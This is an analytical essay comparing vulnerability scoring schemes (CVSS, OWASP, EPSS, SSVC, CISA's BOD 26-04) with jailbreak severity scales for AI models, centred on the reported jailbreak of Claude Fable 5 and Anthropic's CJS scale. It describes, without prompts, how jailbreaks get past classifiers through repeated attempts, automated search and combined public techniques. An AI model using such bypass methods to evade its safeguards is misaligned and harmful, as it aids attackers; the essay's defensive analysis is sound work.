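Suppose an attacker must bypass address randomization to exploit a flaw, and nobody has reported an exploit. The flaw initially scores 7.2. Then somebody releases a tool that automates the whole attack, including the bypass. An analyst might be tempted to change Attack Complexity to Low because the tool's user no longer has to do anything complicated. That change would raise the score to 8.1, which is still rated High.

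The attack still depends on bypassing the protection, and the specification gives address randomization as an example of High complexity. The tool gives attackers something new but leaves the target's defenses unchanged, so the right change is from Unreported to Attacked, which raises the score to 9.2 and makes the flaw Critical. If the release had been only a rough demonstration that others would need to finish, the score would have been 8.2. Attack Complexity should change only if the analyst learns something about the flaw itself, such as a way to reach it without meeting the protection.

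Once attackers have a tool, the protection lowers the score by only 0.1, from 9.3 to 9.2. Adding a race condition doesn't lower it further, because the scoring method treats Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements as one group, and a single obstacle is enough to put a flaw in the lower level. This seems too small a reduction, since Claude Mythos Preview could not repeat most of its ExploitGym successes with standard protections on. But a severity score isn't a probability, and it is based on expert opinion. FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and spread the resulting order over the scale.

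### Whether AI has made CVSS obsolete

This criticism doesn't apply to the scores that most people see. Public databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database usually publish only the Base score and leave the Threat metric for the reader to fill in. If nobody does, the calculation treats it as Attacked. The 9.2 in the database is therefore already calculated as if a working tool exists, so an AI system that writes one can't raise the score.

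AI does weaken the case for lowering a score when no exploit is known. A company that knows of no exploit can set Exploit Maturity to Unreported, which lowers the same flaw's score from 9.2 to 7.2. A few years ago, a flaw might have gone without an exploit for weeks after a patch. A system like exploit_agent could produce one much sooner, and its owners have no reason to tell anyone. FIRST recommends updating threat information as often as possible and automating the updates. A company without reliable information is supposed to leave the metric undefined, which returns the score to 9.2.

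It is less clear whether a general-purpose coding agent counts as a tool that simplifies exploitation. The definition of Attacked includes private tools and doesn't require that a tool be made for one particular flaw. If capable agents count, nearly every flaw is Attacked and the metric no longer distinguishes between flaws. Counting only tools known to work on the flaw in question seems to fit the metric's purpose better, given that even Mythos Preview failed on most of the flaws in ExploitGym.

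An older and stronger complaint about CVSS, already valid before language models could write exploits, is that the Base score treats every flaw as though attackers already had an exploit. Only about 1% of catalogued flaws are publicly exploited, according to *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026), so a team that works down the list by Base score will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks. A few months before the release of CVSS 4.0, the security company Rapid7 (2023) warned that the Base score measures severity and should not be used alone to measure risk.

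### The skill an attack needs and the skill attackers have

The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on application security, includes attackers' skill in its estimate of likelihood, which is the average of eight factors, each rated from 0 to 9. Four factors describe the skill, motive, opportunity and size of a group of attackers. The other four describe the flaw, including how easy it is to discover and how easy it is to exploit. The highest rating for each of those two is "automated tools available", so the method accounts separately for tools that find flaws and tools that exploit them.

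The skill factor runs from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for penetration-testing skills. A higher skill score raises the likelihood score, which looks backwards to anyone who expects easier attacks to be more dangerous. The example below shows an invented flaw before and after someone releases an exploit tool. The other six factors add up to 30 in both cases.

| | Experts, no tool | Experts, with the tool | Novices, with the tool |
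|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Other six factors | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Likelihood (total ÷ 8) | 5.25 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

OWASP classes a likelihood of 6 or more as high and one from 3 up to 6 as medium. The tool raises the rating to high if the evaluator still rates expert attackers. If the evaluator instead rates the novices who can now attack too, the likelihood falls below its level before the tool existed. OWASP's instruction to rate the worst-case group prevents this, because experts are still among the possible attackers.

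Contributors to the OWASP methodology argued about the skill factor for years. On the archived discussion page, kxp43 imagines a one-click exploit that exposes credit card numbers and that anyone could run. kxp43 argues that this should be rated the highest risk, yet its skill factor would be 1. Jameswartell replies that the factor describes the people expected to attack, and that a one-click exploit belongs under ease of exploit. Jameswartell's employer expected foreign governments to target some of its systems but not its entertainment software, so the same bug was riskier in those systems. The published scale follows Jameswartell's reading. The page now opens with a disclaimer that mentions the debate and rules out further edits to the skill factor.

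The two contributors were describing different quantities, the skill an attack requires and the skill a potential attacker has. Roughly, an attacker can succeed if their skill is at least what the attack requires. An average can't represent that condition. Experts facing a flaw exploitable only in theory add 9 + 1 to the total, and novices with a finished tool add 1 + 9. The sums are equal, although perhaps nobody succeeds in the first case and nearly everybody does in the second.

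Automation can lower the skill an attack needs, as a published exploit does, or raise the skill a person has, as a general assistant arguably does. An evaluator counts the same help twice by rating an attack as easy because an agent can carry it out and also rating a novice as skilled because they have that agent.

### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the organisation behind CVSS, publishes the estimated probability that attackers will exploit each catalogued flaw somewhere within the next 30 days. It does not assess how much skill an attack would take. The estimates come from a machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks, which uses characteristics such as the vendor, the flaw's age and whether public exploit code exists.

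If the model is accurate, about 20 out of 1,000 flaws with a score of 2% will come under attack within the month. The forecast counts attacks by experts, novices and programs alike. This makes EPSS more useful than CVSS for predicting what attackers are likely to try, but it doesn't measure how bad a successful attack would be or predict whether a particular company will be the victim.

EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, and it is trained on past attacks. If exploits that used to take weeks to write now take hours, attackers may start exploiting the kinds of flaws they left alone last year, and 6% of the flaws scored at 2% might be attacked. The score also doesn't show when in the 30 days an attack is likely, so a flaw that attackers will exploit this afternoon can have the same score as one they will exploit in four weeks.

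Defenders of EPSS answer that its scores are less backward-looking than this suggests. The model recalculates them every day, and public exploit code is among its inputs, so a new tool can raise a flaw's score before anyone retrains the model. Faster exploitation will also show up in the attack records used to train the next version. EPSS was never meant to override direct evidence, so a team that knows attackers are using a flaw should act on that, whatever the forecast.

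This answer works well for exploits that become public, but less well for private ones, which don't appear in the model's inputs until sensors detect an attack. The effect on the forecasts also depends on which flaws become riskier. If the risk triples for every flaw, the percentages will be too low but the ranking will still be right, and a team that fixes the top-ranked flaws first will lose little. If AI mainly makes obscure software worth attacking, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts, the ranking will be wrong too. Researchers could check which is happening by comparing old forecasts with later attacks, separately for popular and obscure products, although sensors probably miss more of the attacks on obscure ones.

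### SSVC and the question of automation

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) has no score at all. It is a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in CISA (2022), recommended it as a way for organizations to decide which flaws to deal with first. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, lists four questions:

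- Is there no known exploitation, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
- Can attackers reliably automate the exploitation?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the system?
- How much does the system matter to the organization's work and to people's well-being?

CVSS 4.0 has a metric called Automatable, which records whether attackers can automate reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the exploit), delivery and exploitation across many targets. The metric is Supplemental, so it never changes the score, though the same information can change the decision in SSVC.

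SSVC's Automatable value mostly reflects the effort of using an exploit. An exploit that took an expert months to develop would count as automatable if it then spread from machine to machine without help. A flaw that a beginner can exploit would not count if each victim had to be persuaded in a separate phone call. A rating based on skill would put these two in the opposite order, but SSVC's order is more sensible for anyone worried about mass exploitation.

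### Directive BOD 26-04

US civilian agencies now have to act on that question. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a binding directive issued on 10 June 2026, gives as one of its reasons that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. None of the directive's criteria refer to the attacker's skill.

The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack would give total or only partial control. Netzer lists all 16 combinations of these factors, condensed here.

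| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, known exploited | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
| Exposed, not known exploited | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, known exploited | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internal, not known exploited | 60 days | 60 days | next upgrade | next upgrade |

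"Triage" means that the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applies the strictest deadline to every known exploited flaw that gives total control, but that would include one that the table gives 14 days. The table fits a simple pattern in which any three of the four risk factors lead to a three-day deadline.

The invented flaw from the CVSS example is in an exposed server and gives the attacker total control (assuming that controlling the program means controlling the machine). While attackers can't automate the attack and haven't used it, the agency has 14 days. Once the tool that automates it appears, the deadline drops to three days, even if nobody has reported an attack. Neither Attack Complexity nor the CVSS score affects the deadline. In six of the eight pairs of cases that differ only in whether attackers can automate the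 attack, the deadline is shorter when they can.

An agency would have treated the flaw differently under the two directives this one replaces. One, from 2019, set deadlines for internet-facing systems by CVSS severity. The other, from 2021, covered known exploited flaws and gave agencies two weeks to fix newer ones and six months to fix older ones, whatever system they were on, according to Tenable. The new directive also lets agencies postpone some fixes. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The new deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

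The scheme depends on someone answering the automation question for each flaw. CISA says it publishes answers for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put coverage at 45.8% on the day the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers and so has a financial interest in the gap. Carpenter also noted that the data did not cover all flaws and few commercial scanners could use it.

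The answers can also go out of date. Deadlines change when the facts do, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of an agency that gains time by taking a system off the internet. An analyst may have answered no on automation because a person had to adapt the exploit to each target, but coding agents increasingly do that work. If the answer for an exposed system should now be yes, an agency that relies on the old answer may take 14 days to fix a flaw that it should fix in three. CISA and the companies that supply these answers would therefore have to review them as agents improve, starting with those that were no only because the attack needed a person's attention.

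## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and the Fable 5 dispute

CISA issued its directive on software flaws on 10 June 2026. Two days later, another part of the US government acted on a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without a comparable scheme for judging how serious the jailbreak was. The resulting dispute led Anthropic to publish a draft severity scale. Unlike CVSS, the scale takes skill into account, and it separates skill at hacking from skill at getting around a model's safeguards.

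### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June as a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is highly capable at cyberattacks. As CNAS recounts, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for attacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using the model. The department had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the order to 12 June and adds that it also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

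The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. It worried that attackers could use a jailbroken frontier model to obtain offensive capabilities that threaten national security. Anthropic described it as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the only evidence was verbal. Its own tests then showed that several less capable models could find and exploit the same vulnerabilities. According to Resilient Cyber, these included GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

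If those tests were sound, the jailbreak as demonstrated gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the government's concern was broader than the demonstration. A weaker model that can reproduce a few examples may still fail on harder tasks that a jailbroken Fable 5 could do. In ExploitGym, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 managed only a small fraction of the exploits that Claude Mythos Preview did. To find out whether the jailbreak gives attackers more than weaker models do, someone would have to try it on tasks those models had failed.

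"Borderline" is also slightly generous. The researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to write exploit code, and Anthropic included exploit development among the uses it intends to block in the list it published in July.

The episode ended without an agreed rating, but Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) confirmed the result, and the government then lifted the controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models.

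Blocking 99% of attempts can still stop far fewer than 99% of attackers, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are seldom independent, and the company may ban the account before one succeeds.

### The four axes

Anthropic developed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes.

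| Axis | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
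| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

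Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, which makes adding the scores more sensible than it looks. In an idealized version where every extra point multiplies the seriousness by a constant k,

seriousness = c × k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability) = c × k^gain × k^breadth × k^ease × k^discoverability

where c is a constant. Adding points therefore multiplies the factors, much as one would multiply the harm per attack by the number of attacks. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only in spirit, so nobody should read precise ratios into it.

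Zero capability gain needs a special rule because a score of 0 on one axis multiplies the result by k⁰ = 1 instead of reducing it to zero. Without the rule, a well-known jailbreak that adds no capability would still score points for being easy and public. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is 0 and assigns CJS-0. OWASP's average for software flaws has no such rule.

### Hacking skill and prompting skill

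Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. ENISA's smartcard method would put both kinds in one expertise row.

One hypothetical jailbreak needs a skilled prompter and 40 tries, but produces an exploit that gets past a hardened browser. Another is a sentence that anyone can paste, but it produces only code from a beginner's course. Someone using a single skill rating would rate the first as harder and might therefore treat it as less urgent. On Anthropic's scale, the first scores high on gain and low on ease, while the second is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing.

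Unreliable output lowers the gain score. If only some of the exploits work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still supplies the judgement the model was supposed to replace. A jailbreak that produced exploits like the faulty ones for PHP in October would score poorly, even if its code looked professional.

Jailbreaks that help experts get the highest gain scores, and those that help only novices score lower. This makes sense if the worst outcome is an attack that nobody could carry out before, but less so if the danger is that thousands of people can suddenly do what experts have done for years. A jailbreak that turned laymen into competent intruders might add nothing for an expert and still cause more break-ins. High scores for breadth and ease could partly offset its lower gain score. Mitchell also describes a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources a task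 requires as grounds for calling a jailbreak severe, so help for novices still counts.

The other two axes roughly match the distinction between the effort needed to use a technique and the effort needed to find it. Evaluators score ease of weaponization assuming the attacker already has the technique, and discoverability covers obtaining it. But discoverability combines how hard a technique is to find with whether anyone has revealed it. If a program could find a jailbreak overnight, and the one person who has found it reports it in confidence, the case fits Anthropic's descriptions of both a full score (it might as well be public) and a 0 (a trusted reporter is keeping it secret). The full score seems right, because secrecy doesn't protect against people who can find the jailbreak themselves, as another team did with GPT-Red's new type of attack.

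### Raising the level but never lowering it

The calculated level is a floor. Evaluators may raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, for instance when:

- a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software;
- the jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time;
- it becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks.

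They are not allowed to go below the calculated level, which is a sensible precaution because developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Developers' grading criteria are often secret and differ between companies, so a jailbreak that one company rates as top severity may barely matter to another.

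The rule prevents a company from arguing a High down to a Medium after the calculation, but the company can still choose low scores in the first place. Capability gain is the easiest axis to dispute because a 0 there ends the assessment and the score depends on which existing tools the evaluator uses for comparison. Anthropic made that comparison itself in the Fable 5 dispute. With the scale, the two sides could have identified capability gain as their main point of disagreement, but they would probably still have disagreed about it.

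Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale. They also want an appeals process with independent experts and, eventually, an outside clearinghouse that grades every report by the same criteria. Resilient Cyber would prefer to give the work to a body such as OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System covers AI flaws more generally and had reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that scoring system project.

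For now, the developers are keeping the work among themselves. In November, their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the rating considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes.

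### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so it changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. In all three versions of the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak counts as more severe than in the third. The third is set today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

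The flaw's own CVSS Base score would not fall in the same way, because it rates the flaw itself, and an unpatched server remains just as exposed. CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to tools that attackers already have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

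A CJS level can fall because defenses improved or because attackers gained other tools. Log4Shell became harmless for many companies because defenders got scanners and patches. The capability gain from a jailbreak would fall just as far if criminals got a free model that could do the same thing without one. Each jailbreak would then matter less, but attackers as a whole could do more. Someone who watched only the CJS levels might think the situation was improving.

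Weakly protected models can also lower a jailbreak's capability gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. An attacker with $300 can already use the abilities of either of the first two, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 counts only for what it adds beyond them. It could still add a lot in exploit writing, given how poorly Gemini 3.1 Pro did in ExploitGym.

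### The same jailbreak at four dates

Discoverability also changes over time, usually in the opposite direction. Suppose a specialist team spends four months finding a technique that makes a hosted model write exploits for many kinds of flaw. The technique takes one prompt to use, and the team reports it only to the developer. Two months later, somebody publishes a program that finds equivalent prompts overnight for $300. The developer then installs a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. A year after the discovery, free models can write the same exploits without a jailbreak.

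| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists find the technique | high | high | high | 0 |
| The search program comes out | high | high | high | at or near the maximum |
| The new classifier goes live | high | high | lower, because attackers need many retries | depends on whether the program can beat the classifier |
| Free models catch up | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored |

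The target model and the technique are the same in the first two rows, but the total rises by nearly the maximum the discoverability axis can add, which may be enough for a higher level. An evaluator who never updated the original rating would still be treating four months of specialist work as an obstacle, although the search now takes one night.

A better free coding model may write exploits by itself, which lowers the capability gain, but it may also be better at searching for jailbreaks, which raises discoverability. Until the gain reaches 0, an evaluator can't tell from the release of a stronger model whether the severity level should go up or down.

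Anthropic's draft provides for this only in part. It measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, so that score implies a date. It has no similar provision for discoverability, and it sets no interval or event for reassessing an old jailbreak. The floor rule is also unclear. If the first calculated level is a permanent floor, the jailbreak in the table could never drop to CJS-0. The Log4Shell example suggests that each new calculation produces its own floor, but it consists of separate assessments at different dates and never rescores an earlier one.

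A workable rule would be to recalculate after events such as the publication of the technique, the release of a search program that can find it, a fix, or the release of a widely available model with the same abilities. CVSS already works somewhat like this through its Exploit Maturity metric.

For some models, rating one jailbreak at a time may be close to pointless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can switch to another. The discoverability score for such a model should therefore reflect how easily someone can find any working jailbreak, even if the one under review took a specialist months to find.

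The stronger safeguards need rechecking as well. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test, but less than a week after the results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten it to help with cyberattacks. A model can withstand one set of attacks under fixed conditions and still fail against another.

### CNAS's diffusion axis

CNAS proposed four axes for government assessments in a commentary on the dispute, published while Fable 5 was still offline. Two of them, universality and "unlocks", resemble Anthropic's breadth and capability gain axes. Another, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although extending a jailbreak from single exchanges to agent tasks can take much longer than finding it, as it did for UK AISI with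 Fable 5.

The fourth axis, diffusion, is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It ranges from one sophisticated team, to semi-capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. It differs from discoverability, which is how hard it is for an attacker to get the technique. Diffusion is the same kind of quantity as the number of users in the cost-per-attacker formula.

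CNAS also distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, much as ENISA distinguishes a research paper from a finished tool. In the invented example, diffusion should rise as soon as the search program is released, because many more people can then reproduce the jailbreak without a leaked copy of the original prompt. An official who only searched for copies of the prompt online would miss the change.

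Counting people is hard because a government can see that a prompt is on a public website but usually can't see how many private groups have run a search program. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency hold monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. These meetings would be closer to a rescoring schedule than anything in Anthropic's draft, although they would cover the general state of attacks rather than each old rating.

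CNAS wants the response to a jailbreak to depend on its assessed severity. Options for the model range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. If many more people could suddenly carry out cyberattacks, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June the government had used the most drastic option, cutting off public access, before anyone had agreed on the severity.

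### A score without a skill term

0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* leaves out the attacker's skill altogether. 0din, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, calculates a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models, R is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and F is the average quality of the answers. In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. The score is

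10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

The severity score would be 6.95 whether an expert took six months to find the jailbreak or a program found it in about an hour, and whether or not the jailbreak was public.

The score still changes over time, because companies fix their models. If the jailbreak in the example later worked for only one company and two of the ten models, it would score 5.2. Better attack tools don't change the score. Neither does the arrival of other tools that can do what the jailbreak unlocks, because 0din has no equivalent of capability gain. The seven subjects 0din now scores include nerve agents, anthrax and copying text from Harry Potter, which is easier to read without a jailbreak.

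One rule makes difficulty a small factor again. To qualify, a jailbreak must work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because 0din found that those companies' models broke their own rules too easily.

This seems reasonable for ranking bounty submissions, because two evaluators who run the same tests should get similar scores without guessing how clever the author was. A high score shows that a jailbreak is broadly effective, but a company would need other information to decide whether it has a day or a month to respond.

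### Older scores applied to language models

Before anyone designed scales specifically for these attacks, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's method and an older scheme called DREAD to 56 attacks on language models. There were eight attacks of each of seven types, including white-box and black-box jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned training data. DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, so Anthropic's fourth axis has a precedent.

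Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) scored every factor. The researchers averaged the three answers and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical scores they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories, such as Low and High, they used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

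where pᵢ is the share of attacks in category i. If all 56 attacks fall into one category, the entropy is 0 and the factor is useless for ranking them. An even split between two categories gives an entropy of 1.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found little variation, especially in factors with a fixed set of values, such as those in CVSS. More general factors varied somewhat more. They conclude that evaluators need more flexible scales made for language models.

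The conclusion is plausible, since CVSS was designed for flaws that let attackers damage or take over computers, and a jailbreak may do neither. But averaging the three AI systems' scores could have caused some of the uniformity. Scores of 3, 6 and 9 for one attack and 6, 6 and 6 for another both average 6, which hides the disagreement about the first attack.

The accuracy check was also small, covering only nine known software flaws. The AI systems' CVSS values fully matched the published ones for seven of them. Their SSVC answers matched on 27 of 36 questions but agreed completely for only one flaw. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in old flaws. Such changes can explain different answers about current exploitation, but they seem less likely to explain disagreement about whether a flaw gives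 an attacker partial or total control.

Low variation in scores on a skill factor could also mean either that evaluators missed real differences in difficulty or that published tools had made the attacks similarly easy to repeat. To tell these apart, researchers would have to score the difficulty of finding each attack separately from the difficulty of using it.

### Whether jailbreak ratings should include skill

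The best argument for a skill term is that it helps developers decide how quickly to act. If an attack takes a specialist months to find and only a trusted reporter knows it, the developer has some time to build a careful fix. Treating every jailbreak as an emergency would mean blocking more harmless requests, or more suspensions like the one in June. Anthropic already made Fable 5's classifiers block some harmless requests deliberately, and Resilient Cyber reports that security professionals complain about being unable to do legitimate work. Its author triggered the classifier by asking Fable 5 about jailbreak research.

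The argument against it is that a skill estimate can become outdated faster than any other part of the rating. A new search program can remove months of apparent protection, and the developer may not hear about the program for a while. CVSS avoids part of this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows everything about the flaw. A jailbreak scale could likewise assume that the technique is public. This would overstate the urgency of some jailbreaks, but it would not lead a developer to wait because of an obstacle that no longer exists.

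Evidence about real attackers gives this side some support. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors, and that orchestration now does, meaning roughly how well someone coordinates AI systems and tools in an operation. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, and skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection. It also concerns the skill attackers have, while the discoverability axis concerns the skill a jailbreak requires. The study is therefore a good reason not to judge a user's risk by their technical ability, but a weaker reason to ignore how hard a jailbreak is to find.

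It seems better to keep the skill terms but stop adding them to the rest. Anthropic already describes its axes in two pairs. Gain and breadth show what a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease and discoverability show how quickly it could become a real problem. When all the scores are added together, a very dangerous jailbreak that only one team can find may get the same total as a much milder one that is all over the internet. The developer should block the milder one immediately. It has time to test a fix properly for the more dangerous one, but it should also watch for new search programs and warn the companies most at risk. Two separate, dated scores would show the developer which case it faces.

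Neither score would reflect where the model is used. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer can't assess this risk for every customer, so companies would have to do it themselves, but most never made the equivalent adjustments to their CVSS scores.

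## Risk thresholds defined by the attacker's skill

A severity scale rates a jailbreak that someone has already found. Developers also have to decide beforehand which models need strong safeguards, and the largest companies have published policies for this. These policies set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a company plans to strengthen its protections. Some thresholds specify whom a model would help, from novices to experts, and the targets for some safeguards specify whom they should stop.

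### Novices, specialists and states

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold when it could take the place of a "world-leading specialist", one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

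OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each risk area. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention.

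OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention the user's skill. A model is rated High if, for example, it automates complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many critical systems by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes almost the same High capability as help for "small organizations". OpenAI doesn't explain why only the newer document mentions who would benefit.

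| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Whom the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams without a leading specialist | Well-resourced, well-staffed attackers |
| Anthropic, automated research | No particular person | Everyone, including teams backed by top-tier states |
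| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices | Malicious users |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | No particular person | Malicious users, and the model itself if misaligned |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities" the model would need to do so.

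All three companies changed their approach in 2026 or announced that they would. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and revised the threshold for new weapons in May. In 2025, it had a threshold for models that would substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, but the current weapons thresholds don't mention states. Google DeepMind added lower Tracked Capability Levels in April, to catch significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considered this an improvement but noted that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

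OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called a rewrite. One reason for the change was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, because with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any area, and the company could assign the rating without deciding what counts as a novice.

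### Helping an attacker and stopping one

The people a model helps and the people its safeguards should stop are defined by different skills. For biological weapons, these skills are virology and jailbreaking, respectively. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale similarly separates hacking skill from prompting skill.

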